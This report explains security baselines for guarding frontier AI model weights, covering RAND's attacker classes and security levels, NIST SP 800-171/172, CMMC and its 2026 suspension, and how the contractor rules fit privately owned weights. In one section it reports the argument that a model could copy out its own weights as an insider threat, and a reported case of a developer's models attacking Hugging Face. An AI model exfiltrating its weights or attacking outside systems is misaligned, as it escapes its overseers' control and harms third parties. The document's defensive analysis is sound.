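# Security baselines for protecting frontier model weights at private developers

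## Model weights, their likely thieves and how security baselines work

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. The most valuable weights belong to frontier developers, the private companies that train models matching or exceeding the most capable ones of the time. Companies have always had a commercial reason to guard their weights. As models grow more capable, a theft could also harm people with no connection to the developer, for instance if the thief uses the model to break into computer systems or help design a weapon.

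A security baseline is a fixed set of controls, or required security measures, that serves as the starting point for protecting a class of systems. The US government has written several baselines, mostly for its own systems and those of its contractors. Most bind a private company only when it has signed an agreement with an agency, so a developer without such an agreement can decide how well to protect its weights, unless another law applies.

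### What a thief gains

Training adjusts billions of numerical parameters that together represent the model's knowledge, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organization RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, in addition to the data and research that went into each. A thief who copies the finished file gets the result of all that spending without paying for it.

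According to RAND, a thief who has the weights still needs computing power and the model's architecture. The computing power is for inference, or running the finished model, which in 2024 cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). The architecture is the arrangement of the network that the weights fit into, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights. Neither requires further training. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a stolen weight file, which gives "immediate, deployable capability", with a stolen training method, which helps only a thief who has the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

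A thief can also remove the model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who can edit the weights can train the refusals away. The evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor, told CBS News that safeguards on such models are "effectively meaningless". Developers also have little ability to see what users do with a model on their own hardware, as NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, points out. A developer can close the account of a customer who misuses its service, but it has no way to recall copied weights.

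Weights are easier to guard than most of a developer's other secrets. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture, but RAND estimated in 2024 that a frontier weight file ran to terabytes, which makes copying it slower and easier to notice. Most people who use the weights also never need access to the whole file.

Developers have to protect many copies of the same weights. RAND distinguishes five environments that need protection: the training system; the research environment, where staff fine-tune and study trained models; internal deployment for the company's own use; the public service that answers customers' requests; and on-premises deployment, where another organization runs the model on its own machines. The public service has to stay online, so the developer cannot protect it by disconnecting it. Copies also end up in places nobody planned for. In *Security*, a talk dated May 30,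 2025, Thiergart said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, a practice she expected to decline. A thief needs only one copy, and can take it from a poorly protected research server even if the public service has excellent protection.

### Five classes of attacker

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from RAND's 2024 report, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of frontier AI companies. The report sorts attacks into five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each by the strongest class of attacker that a system at that level should probably stop.

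| Class | Comparable effort | Budget, up to | Typical actors | Level needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
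| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year, with state resources | $10 million | Many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, with expertise ahead of the public state of the art | $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

OC3 includes two very different kinds of attacker, criminal syndicates and insiders such as a disgruntled researcher. The researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a syndicate, but she already has a password and a reason to be near the weights. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap.

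Above OC3, spending is a poor measure of how dangerous an attacker is. A state can intercept communications, give its agents legal cover and reuse tools built for earlier operations. Security analysts often measure a system's strength by the cost of breaking into it, but RAND warns that this is misleading when the attacker is a state, because the next operation may cost very little once the tools exist.

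The report lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Some are mundane, such as exploiting software that the owner hasn't updated. Others target people, through bribery, extortion or getting the attacker's own candidate hired. Others reconstruct information from the physical signals that equipment gives off. Some of the tools are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

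The experts helped score how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), assuming that the victim was an average technology company. RAND used the scores to help assign defenses to levels, generally placing a defense against a vector at the lowest level whose matching attacker scored above 1 on that vector. Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for every class up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5. A company that has prepared thoroughly for criminals may therefore have no defense against some state attacks.

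The scores describe a single operation, but attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a one-in-twenty chance of success, twenty independent attempts have about a 64 percent chance of at least one success. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought that the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The wording of the levels reflects this. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. The upper half of the scale is best read as informed opinion about attackers who take care not to leave evidence. RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024 and expected that developers would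 need help from the national security community to attain it. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since drafted a standard for that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

### Where developers stand

Outsiders can only estimate how secure the leading laboratories are. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry. In May 2025 she guessed that most laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few of the most advanced might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. She also noted that no company states its level publicly.

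A year later the guesses were slightly higher. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an opinion essay from the spring of 2026, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. It also finds isolated SL4 measures in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, including a rule that only approved programs may run on certain machines. Anthropic had also limited how fast data can leave its network, but it enforced the limit in the network, while SL4 requires enforcement in hardware. The essay gives no assessment results to support its SL3 estimate. It also describes a run of lapses at Anthropic as the sign of a low baseline posture, which is hard to reconcile with a level that is supposed to stop criminal syndicates and insiders.

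Few losses of model weights are publicly known. In 2024 RAND reported that at least one leading model, and perhaps two, had leaked irretrievably. It cited press coverage of a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and of a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. Neither citation describes a foreign intelligence service breaking into a data center.

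Other losses came close to the weights but, as far as anyone has disclosed, did not reach them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says that a hacker reportedly entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed source code for its programming tool Claude Code. The following month, an unauthorized group reportedly reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through access Anthropic had given a contractor. The group could use the model, which is a serious failure, but the essay does not report that it copied the weights. Thiergart also reports that a Google engineer left with more than 500 documents on chip design.

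The short list of publicly known incidents is weak evidence of safety. Many national security experts told RAND that the public never hears about the great majority of the best-resourced state attacks that the experts know of, and most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a developer may report no theft because it hasn't noticed one.

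Thiergart argues that a model can itself be an insider threat, because a model working inside its developer's network has legitimate access that it could use to copy out its own weights. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*).

### How a baseline works

A developer worried that a single disgruntled researcher might steal the weights can require two-person approval, so that nobody may copy them unless a second authorized person agrees. RAND includes a measure of this kind among its defenses for SL3.

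The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes a general catalog of security controls called SP 800-53, including controls for passwords, locked doors, staff screening and logging. No organization needs every control in the catalog. A baseline is a ready-made selection of controls for a class of systems, typically grouped by how much harm a breach would do. The catalog lists two-person approval as "dual authorization", so the developer can use that control instead of inventing its own.

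The developer then **tailors** the baseline to its own systems. It adds dual authorization if the baseline lacks it, and removes or replaces any control that makes no sense for a data center full of AI chips. Dual authorization may itself need adapting. A long training run automatically saves copies of the partly trained model day and night, so two people cannot approve each one. For those copies, the developer might let software approve transfers to a short list of fixed destinations, record each transfer, and require two people to approve any change to the list.

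General security frameworks have moved toward letting each organization define its own requirements. RAND grants that this suits a company that answers mainly for its own economic well-being. But organizations then reach very different ideas of what adequate security means, and when model weights are stolen, outsiders bear part of the loss. Predefined levels reduce this problem, but a company may attend to the list and neglect a weakness that it omits. A developer that tailors its own baseline can remove whatever requirements it finds inconvenient, unless someone else has to approve the result.

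Many controls contain a parameter, a blank for the organization to fill in. For dual authorization, the parameter is the set of actions that need two approvals. Our imaginary developer might require two approvals for any transfer of weights out of the weight enclave, the isolated part of the network that holds the only systems with direct access to the weights. It could add that the person who requests a transfer may not be one of the two approvers, and that an approval expires after an hour.

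Small differences in wording matter a great deal at this step. If the developer had written "copying weights to removable storage", a researcher could send the whole file over the network without asking anyone, and the company would still be following its control. Controls with no explicit blank have the same problem. A separate list of AI security measures from RAND includes the instruction to "Encrypt model weights and restrict access to authorized personnel only". The instruction sets no limit on how many people a company may authorize, so a company with 20 authorized people and a company with 2,000 could both claim to follow it. Some of the experts interviewed for the 2024 report wanted the number cut to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

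An overlay is a published, reusable tailoring of a baseline for one kind of system or threat, so developers who face the same threat don't each have to repeat the work. A weight-security overlay could add dual authorization to an existing baseline, specify that it applies to transfers out of the enclave, and explain how to treat automatic copies during training. The *SL5 Control Catalog* takes this form, with a baseline drawn from SP 800-53 and a Pentagon cloud standard, and further overlays for users to select. NIST is also developing overlays for AI systems, according to CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*.

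General catalogs need this help because they were written for other systems. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* examines SP 800-53 and several other widely used standards to find where their assumptions about architecture, visibility and enforcement points fail in data centers that train frontier models. An overlay can correct such an assumption once for everyone who adopts it.

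An assessment checks whether the required controls are in place and work. For dual authorization, an assessor could read the written rule and ask the approvers what they check before they agree, but this gives little evidence that the control works. A better test is to request a transfer with only one approval and see whether the system refuses, then try again from an administrator's account, which may bypass the approval software. The assessor could also check whether the log lists two names for each of last month's transfers.

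A clean result holds only for the systems the assessor examined. If a researcher keeps a second copy of the weights on a server outside the enclave, a thief can take that copy without needing dual authorization, even if the dual authorization control passed every test. The scope of the assessment therefore deserves as much scrutiny as the controls within it.

### Standards and legal hooks

Nothing in this procedure requires a developer to start it. A standard describes what an organization should do, but it binds a particular company only through a legal hook, which is a contract, license, statute or order that makes the requirement mandatory. RAND stated explicitly that its level benchmarks were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and the safety policies that commit developers to certain security measures began as voluntary documents.

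The legal force of the two-person rule depends on where it appears, even if the wording is the same. NIST's catalog lists it as an option. If a company adopts it as internal policy, management can drop it at any time. If an agency writes it into a contract, the company is obligated to that agency to follow it while the contract runs, for the systems and information the contract covers. A statute could impose it on every frontier developer, including those that don't want government business.

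A later RAND study of how governments enforce security standards in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care treats requirements as only one of four elements of a working regime, along with verification of compliance, enforcement mechanisms, and leadership and institutional capacity. For dual authorization, this means that someone needs the right to inspect the approval system, the skill to recognize a bypass and the power to act on it.

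The hook also determines which information the rule protects. The US contractor rules cover controlled unclassified information, which is unclassified information that the government or someone acting on its behalf holds and that a law or policy requires them to protect. A company that trains a model with its own money, for its own customers, does not obviously hold the weights on the government's behalf.

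## The US defense contractor baseline, NIST SP 800-171 and CMMC

The Pentagon buys goods and services from roughly 200,000 private companies, many of which keep sensitive government information on their own computers. Several rules protect that information. A government-wide regulation defines controlled unclassified information (CUI), and a contract clause requires companies to protect CUI according to SP 800-171, a NIST standard. A Pentagon program called Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) checks whether they comply. In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the most demanding part of the checking, but contractors still have to protect the information.

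### What the rules protect

Part 2002 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations defines controlled unclassified information (CUI) for the whole executive branch. According to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from Congress's audit agency, GAO, the information must have a link to the government, and a law, regulation or government-wide policy must require or allow agencies to restrict how people handle it. An official cannot designate a document as CUI just because they think it would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

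The definition excludes classified information, which has its own rules. It also excludes information that a private organization keeps in its own systems, unless the information came from an agency or was created or possessed for one. If a manufacturer draws a missile part under a Pentagon contract, the drawing is probably CUI, because the company made it for the government and the law restricts military technical data. The company's payroll records aren't CUI, even if they are stored on the same server.

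Contractors also hold federal contract information, a broader and less sensitive category. It covers any information not meant for public release that the government provides, or that a company generates for the government, under a contract.

### How a contract makes the standard binding

Clause 252.204-7012 of DFARS, the Pentagon's supplement to the general federal purchasing regulations, requires contractors to meet SP 800-171 on any system that holds "covered defense information". This is roughly the CUI that the Pentagon supplies for a contract or that the contractor collects, develops or stores while performing it. The contractor must also report cyber incidents within 72 hours. If it stores the information with an outside cloud provider, the provider has to meet requirements equivalent to the Moderate baseline of FedRAMP, the federal program that authorizes cloud services.

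The contractor must include the same clause in any subcontract that involves the information, and the subcontractor must do the same with its own suppliers. A machine shop that has never dealt with the Pentagon can therefore have to meet 110 security requirements because of an order from another company.

The SP 800-171 requirements apply to systems that handle CUI, so at many companies they cover only part of the business. A company can keep CUI on a small separate network, apply SP 800-171 there and run the rest of its computers as it likes. This is a sensible way to save money, but an outsider may learn little about the company's other systems from its compliance.

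### How NIST chose the requirements

NIST built SP 800-171 by tailoring the moderate baseline of its general catalog, SP 800-53. Federal agencies use that baseline for systems where a breach would do serious but not severe harm, and the CUI regulation calls for at least that level of confidentiality. The starting point therefore reflects how much damage a leak would cause, whereas RAND developed its Security Levels by asking what would stop a given class of attacker.

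NIST then removed controls that were the government's responsibility, such as having a senior official formally authorize a system to operate. It also removed controls that had little to do with confidentiality, including most of the rules on backup sites and disaster recovery, because losing data in a fire does not disclose it to anyone. Finally, it dropped measures that it expected any competent company to have already, such as a written policy for each area of security.

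Revision 2 of SP 800-171, from 2020, contains 110 requirements in 14 families. Revision 3, from May 2024, has 97 in 17 families. The lower number is misleading because NIST merged many requirements and combined several duties into one. The companion guide for assessors, SP 800-171A, divides the requirements into individual points to verify, with 320 for Revision 2 and more than 400 for Revision 3. Revision 3 also explicitly requires written policies, which NIST had previously assumed companies would have without being told.

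Revision 3 also adds dozens of organization-defined parameters, which are values that an agency can set. The company sets any that the agency leaves open. Revision 2 mostly uses phrases such as "periodically" and "a defined period", which leave the choice to the company. But under the Code of Federal Regulations' *CMMC Model* section, "periodically" can mean any regular interval that the contractor picks, up to one year.

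CMMC still uses Revision 2. The same section incorporates that revision by name, so a newer edition from NIST does not change what assessors check until the Pentagon amends the rule. The contract clause originally required whichever revision was current when the Pentagon invited bids, so new contracts would have moved to Revision 3 as soon as NIST published it. The Pentagon prevented this in May 2024 with a special order that fixed the clause to Revision 2.

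### Three levels of checking

The clause at first relied on contractors to follow the standard with little outside checking. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that they did not follow it consistently. The Pentagon created CMMC the following year, cut it from five levels to three after complaints about its complexity, and began writing it into contracts on November 10, 2025. Officials choose the level for each contract based on how sensitive the information is.

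| Level | Information | Requirements | Source | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | Federal purchasing clause 52.204-21 | The company, every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | SP 800-171 Revision 2 | The company or, for defense-related CUI, an accredited outside firm, every three years |
| 3 | Critical CUI | 110 plus 24 | SP 800-171 Revision 2 and selected parts of SP 800-172 | A Pentagon assessment center, every three years |

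At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still meets the requirements. The outside firms at Level 2 are called CMMC third-party assessment organizations, or C3PAOs. The Cyber AB, a private accreditation body, authorizes them under a contract with the Pentagon. Each C3PAO must first pass a Level 2 assessment of its own systems by the Pentagon's center. The contractor hires and pays the C3PAO.

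The 24 extra requirements at Level 3 are the only ones in the program that NIST wrote to counter advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled and well-funded attackers who stay inside a network for a long time. The Pentagon set many of the values that NIST left open. A contractor must run a security operations center around the clock, be able to deploy an incident response team within 24 hours, and conduct a penetration test at least once a year. It must also isolate systems physically or logically and block any device it doesn't recognize from connecting, but the 24 don't include dual authorization.

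An assessor at Level 2 works through SP 800-171A one requirement at a time, reading documents, interviewing staff and testing systems. The first requirement is to limit access to authorized users, programs acting for them and authorized devices. The guide splits this into six points, two for each group. The company must have identified the authorized users, programs and devices, and it must allow access only to those. It must satisfy all six points to meet the requirement.

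### Why a score of 95 can fail

A company starts with 110 points and loses 5, 3 or 1 for each requirement it fails, depending on how much the gap exposes. The lowest possible score is −203. Only multifactor authentication and encryption can earn partial credit. A company can't receive a score without a system security plan, which describes its systems and how it protects them.

A company that scores below 110 can still obtain conditional status, which lets it win contracts while it fixes the remaining gaps. Under section 170.21 of the CMMC rule, the company's score divided by the number of requirements must be at least 0.8, or 88 points. The rule also restricts which gaps a company may leave for later.

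| Missed requirements | Points lost | May the company defer them? |
|---|---|---|
| One worth 5 points | 5 | No |
| Two worth 3 points | 6 | No, apart from one encryption case |
| Four worth 1 point | 4 | Yes, unless the rule excludes them by name |
| Total | 15 | Score: 95 |

The company scores seven points above the threshold but still fails, because it may defer only requirements worth one point. The one exception is the 3-point deduction for encrypting CUI with a product that lacks federal validation. That exception could cover at most one of the company's two 3-point gaps. The rule also bars any company from deferring six specific requirements, including the security plan, visitor escorts and logs of physical access.

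To obtain conditional status, our contractor has to fix the 5-point gap and both 3-point gaps (or only one of them, if the other is the encryption case). If it fixes all three, its score is 106, and it has 180 days to close the four remaining one-point gaps before the status expires. Another company could miss 22 deferrable one-point requirements, score exactly 88 and obtain conditional status without fixing anything first. A score is therefore weak evidence of whether a contractor has passed, unless one also knows which requirements it missed.

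This is much stricter than what came before. From late 2020 the Pentagon required contractors to calculate a score and submit it to a government database, but set no minimum. A company could report a negative score, give a date by which it expected to reach 110, and still be eligible for contracts.

### Self-reported scores and later findings

The widest published gap between a reported score and a later finding involves MORSECORP, a defense contractor in Massachusetts. The company reported a score of 104 in January 2021, but in July 2022 a consultant it had hired put the true score at −142. According to the Justice Department, the company corrected its entry only in June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the case under the False Claims Act. The act lets the government recover up to three times its losses from anyone who knowingly submits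 a false claim for payment.

A larger settlement followed on November 3, 2026. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) describes the allegations against two related aerospace companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. The government alleged that they lacked proper security plans for much of the period from 2018 to 2024. It also alleged that they left out required controls, submitted inaccurate assessments, and stored defense documents with a cloud provider without ensuring that it met the required standard. The government did not allege that anyone had stolen data. A contractor can therefore face a large bill for misreporting its security even if no attacker exploited the weaknesses.

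Cases like these show that self-assessment can go badly wrong, but they don't show how common the problem is, because prosecutors choose cases where something has gone wrong. The wider evidence comes mostly from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Poireault, 2026) cites an October 2025 report by CyberSheath, a compliance firm, in which 1 percent of contractors felt fully prepared. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two industry surveys which found that by August 2026 contractors felt more confident, but their ability to prove that they complied had not kept up.

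### Costs and the supply of assessors

In 2021 the Pentagon estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on its type. Contractors cite larger sums because they include the work needed to pass. Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company, told a House subcommittee in November 2026 that he had received a quote of just under $200,000. The quote covered preparation, the outside assessor and any repairs, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

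Much of that money would go on security that the contract clause has required since the end of 2017. A contractor that had met SP 800-171 all along would mainly need to pay for the assessment and the paperwork. Complaints about the cost of CMMC are therefore partly about the cost of SP 800-171 itself, or evidence that the company had not been following it.

The supply of assessors appears too small. In December 2025, GAO counted 92 authorized C3PAOs, another 28 at earlier stages of the process, and 633 certified assessors. Poireault reports that about 80,000 companies are expected to need an outside assessment. If each needed one every three years, the 92 firms would each have to carry out about 290 a year. Experts quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) said that the program needed thousands of these assessors and had only around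 100.

*The CMMC Pause is Not a Pass* (2026), a press release from Magna5, a company that helps contractors comply, disputes that there was a shortage. It says that many C3PAOs had had free capacity for months and that the deeper problem was that many contractors weren't ready for an assessment. Both accounts could be true. Assessors may well have had empty weeks while few contractors felt ready to book them, and they could still have been overwhelmed once certification became a condition of winning work.

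GAO found that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage of private assessors. Officials said that department leaders could issue waivers, but GAO warned that frequent waivers might defeat the program's purpose of verifying compliance. In March 2026, the Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to plan for such risks, but it suspended the requirement four months later.

### The 2026 suspension and reform review

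CMMC was scheduled to take effect in four phases. Phase 1 began in November 2025 and required self-assessments. Phase 2 would have introduced outside assessments from November 10, 2026, followed by Level 3 in 2027 and full implementation in 2028.

On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended all phases of CMMC after Phase 1. According to MeriTalk's *DOD CMMC Task Force Seeks Industry Input on Cybersecurity Reforms* (2026), the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity", which she said were driving small businesses out of defense work. She gave a task force 60 days to review the program.

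The Pentagon told contracting officers to remove outside assessments and Level 3 from open solicitations. Officers must also remove both from existing contracts, either before the next option period or at the next routine modification, as National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026) explains. Program offices may still require self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2. Clause 252.204-7012 and SP 800-171 Revision 2 remain in force, and the government can still assess selected contractors itself. But the suspension has removed the outside assessors and the program's 24 requirements against advanced attackers, although officials may ask for additional protections where the law allows.

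The review drew more than 1,100 responses. In September Davies said that over half of the respondents supported the pause and some reform (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). She criticized CMMC for checking security at a single point in time, although threats change constantly, and for ignoring the machinery on factory floors. The first criticism is fair, but it applies equally to the self-assessments she kept, which also lack an independent assessor.

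The responses don't fully match the official reasons for the pause. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a security company's blog post, relays a Federal News Network investigation into internal Pentagon summaries of 997 responses, 509 of them from the defense industry. Respondents often cited software licenses, specialized systems, documentation and uncertainty about what they had to protect, and some cited the price of outside assessments. Suspending those assessments does little to reduce the other expenses, because the standard that causes most of them still applies.

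Poor marking of CUI seems to be a large part of the problem. Witnesses at the November hearing said that officials and prime contractors, the companies that deal directly with the Pentagon, mark information inconsistently. A small company may then have to secure an entire package of files because a few are sensitive. Allison Giddens, who co-owns a manufacturer in Georgia, pointed out that suppliers can't work from redacted engineering drawings, because the details they need are often the sensitive ones. Lattie said the task force had concluded that clearer marking would do the most to reduce the number of companies facing these costs.

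In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported on the task force's short- and medium-term options. According to Hive Systems' summary, these include better marking, more consistent guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security frameworks, and a move to Revision 3. The task force also discussed restarting Phase 2 in a narrower form. The Pentagon had approved none of this by October 30. Phase 2 did not begin on November 10, and the pause was still in place when the House subcommittee met on November 18.

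Some contractors will need an outside certificate anyway, because prime contractors can require their subcontractors to have one. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports a summer survey by Redspin, a firm that carries out assessments and so has an interest in the results. Only 23.3 percent of the prime contractors surveyed were relaxing the Phase 2 requirements for their subcontractors, while 39.5 percent were still deciding. About 78 percent of all respondents had a Level 2 certificate or were still working toward certification.

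## Applying the contractor baseline to privately owned weights

In December 2025 Congress told the Pentagon to write a security framework that covers model weights and, as far as feasible, to build it onto existing programs such as CMMC. Reusing the contractor baseline has advantages because thousands of companies already know SP 800-171, assessors have a guide for checking it, and a contract clause makes it binding. But NIST wrote SP 800-171 to keep government information secret on contractors' systems, and a frontier developer's weights usually aren't government information. Weights also differ greatly from a file such as an engineering drawing, because they take up multiple terabytes and thousands of chips use them all day.

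### Which weights the existing rules cover

Weights that a developer trained with its own money for its own business aren't CUI, however much harm a thief could do with them, because they lack the link to the government that the definition requires.

A developer that sells only to private customers has no Pentagon contract and holds no CUI, so neither SP 800-171 nor CMMC applies to it. The Pentagon couldn't close this gap by writing a stricter contract clause, because it has no contract with the developer.

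Suppose the Pentagon buys access to the model as a hosted service, so the developer runs the model and military staff send it requests. Deals for access to commercial models are already common. In 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts with four frontier AI companies, each worth up to $200 million (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). If a request contains CUI, the machines that process it have to meet the required security standard. Those machines also hold the weights in memory while they answer, so the controls meant to protect the request also protect that copy of the weights.

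The developer's other copies of the weights aren't protected this way if they sit on separate systems. Separating them also saves the developer money, because each system covered by the rules costs money to secure and document. Even on machines that handle CUI, the weights are protected partly by accident, because SP 800-171 requires the company to control where CUI flows. An assessor would therefore check how the military's requests could leave the system, but might never check how the weights could.

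The case for applying the baseline to the weights is stronger if the Pentagon pays the developer to fine-tune or further train a model on defense data, such as maintenance records for a fighter aircraft. If the records are CUI, the training system has to meet SP 800-171. The new weights are probably CUI too. The developer made them for the government, and a thief might be able to extract some of the records from them because models can reproduce passages from their training data.

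But the contract doesn't change the status of the base model, which the company already trained for itself. Developers often fine-tune by training an adapter, a small set of additional weights, without changing the original weights. The adapter might then be CUI while the base model, which supplies nearly all of the capability, is not. If the developer changes the original weights instead, the result is a complete new model, and the rules protect all of it. Either way, a thief who wants general capability can still take the base model from the company's ordinary servers.

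The CUI regulation doesn't mention model weights, so a lawyer could argue about the details of the last two cases. The parties could also agree to stronger protection in a particular contract. But the Pentagon can't count on having a contract with every leading developer. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies, not including Anthropic, to use their AI on its classified networks. According to Vincent, the Pentagon and Anthropic had fallen out over restrictions on military use of Anthropic's models. A contract-based rule can therefore fail to cover a developer because of a dispute unrelated to how well it guards its weights.

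### What SP 800-172 adds

SP 800-172 is NIST's supplement to SP 800-171 for CUI that belongs to critical programs or high-value assets. NIST wrote it to counter advanced persistent threats (skilled, long-term intruders). SP 800-171 mainly protects the secrecy of information, while SP 800-172 is also meant to keep attackers from altering it or making it unavailable. NIST assumes that some attackers will get in, so the requirements are meant to limit what an intruder can do and help the organization keep working during an attack, as well as to make systems harder to penetrate.

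The 2021 edition of SP 800-172 contains 35 requirements, and an agency selects the ones it needs. CMMC's Level 3 uses 24 of them. In September 2025 NIST released a final draft of a new edition, numbered Revision 3 to match the newest SP 800-171, but the CMMC rule refers to the 2021 edition by name. SP 800-172 also applies to CUI, so it has the same legal gap as SP 800-171, but it would be more useful to anyone writing a rule for weights.

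### Eight requirements on an accelerator cluster

A hypothetical developer has a 2-terabyte weight file and a cluster of several thousand accelerators, the specialized chips that train and run AI models. The table applies eight requirements from the two standards to this cluster. All eight make sense for weights, but each leaves open a choice that could determine whether it stops an attacker.

| Requirement | Source | What it would mean for the weights | What a weight rule would have to specify |
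|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | SP 800-171 | Approved programs can read the file, while most staff can only send requests to the model | How many people may read the file itself |
| Information flow | Both | Data leaves the enclave only through approved gateways | How much data may leave per day |
| Encryption | SP 800-171 | The file is encrypted in storage and on the network | Who controls the keys |
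| Personnel screening | Both | The company checks researchers, administrators and data-center technicians | How deep the checks go and how often to repeat them |
| Logging | SP 800-171 | The system records which person or program read or copied the file | Which events raise an alarm |
| Dual authorization | SP 800-172 | Two people approve a transfer out of the enclave | Which other actions need two approvals |
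| Isolation | SP 800-172 | The cluster is separate from email, web browsing and staff laptops | Which outside connections may remain |
| Signed software | SP 800-172 | Machines check a cryptographic signature before they run important software | Whether this includes experimental research code |

Limits on information flow work better for weights than for documents. A drawing of a few megabytes can leave in an ordinary email, so a filter has to recognize it to stop it. The weight file is so large that a limit on total outgoing data can work without inspecting its contents. The 2-terabyte file would take about four and a half hours to leave at one gigabit per second, but more than 18 days at ten megabits per second, which gives the company time to notice.

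The limit has to cover all the enclave's connections together, or a thief can split the file among them. A thief can also shrink the file by storing each number less precisely, though this usually lowers the model's quality. Cutting the file to a quarter of its size would reduce an 18-day transfer to less than five days. SP 800-171 requires a company to control the flow of information but doesn't specify a limit on volume, so a company without one could still comply.

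The requirements for encrypting stored data carry over almost unchanged. For data in transit, SP 800-171 lets a company rely on physical safeguards instead of encryption, and this exception matters more for a cluster than for an office. When a large model is split across accelerators, they exchange data constantly, so a developer may prefer to leave traffic inside its locked data hall unencrypted. The locks would not stop a technician who has access to the hall and has been recruited by a foreign intelligence service.

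The screening requirement is similarly vague. SP 800-171 requires companies to screen people before giving them access but doesn't say what to look for. A criminal-record check might be enough to comply, although someone recruited by a foreign intelligence service could easily have a clean record. SP 800-172 calls for deeper screening and for reassessing people who already have access. The Pentagon left this requirement out of CMMC Level 3, along with dual authorization. If it extended CMMC to weights by copying Level 3, it would omit two of the strongest measures against insiders.

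A small manufacturer can isolate its controlled unclassified information (CUI) by keeping the drawings that contain it on a few computers. An AI developer can't isolate its weights as cheaply, because they are on some of its busiest and most expensive machines. Its public service must also accept requests from the internet, so the developer can at most isolate that service behind a narrow interface that receives requests and returns answers.

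Requiring signed software is also difficult because researchers may change their code many times a day. If the company signs every change automatically, the signature proves only that the code passed through the company's system, not that a second person checked it for a hidden instruction to copy the weights. A rule for protecting weights could require human review for any program that can read the whole weight file, while letting researchers run other code freely.

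### What the standards leave unprotected

The encryption requirements don't cover the weights while accelerators are using them. An accelerator normally calculates with unencrypted numbers, so the system decrypts the weights into the accelerator's memory. An attacker who has taken control of the machine may be able to read them there without breaking any encryption. SP 800-171 requires companies to prevent leaks through shared resources, such as memory that passes from one user to another, but that doesn't protect the weights from someone who administers the machine. Developers could use hardware protections against such a person, but neither standard requires them.

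Researchers' access is harder to limit than that of most contractor staff, because studying and changing models is their job. A researcher who fine-tunes a model creates a new copy of its weights, and one who studies its internal workings may need to examine every part of it. Least privilege limits people to the access their work requires, so a company can give hundreds of researchers full access by saying their work requires it. It could instead let them submit experiments to the enclave and receive only limited results, although this would slow some work. RAND's experts disagreed about how few people could reasonably have direct access, and neither NIST standard settles the question.

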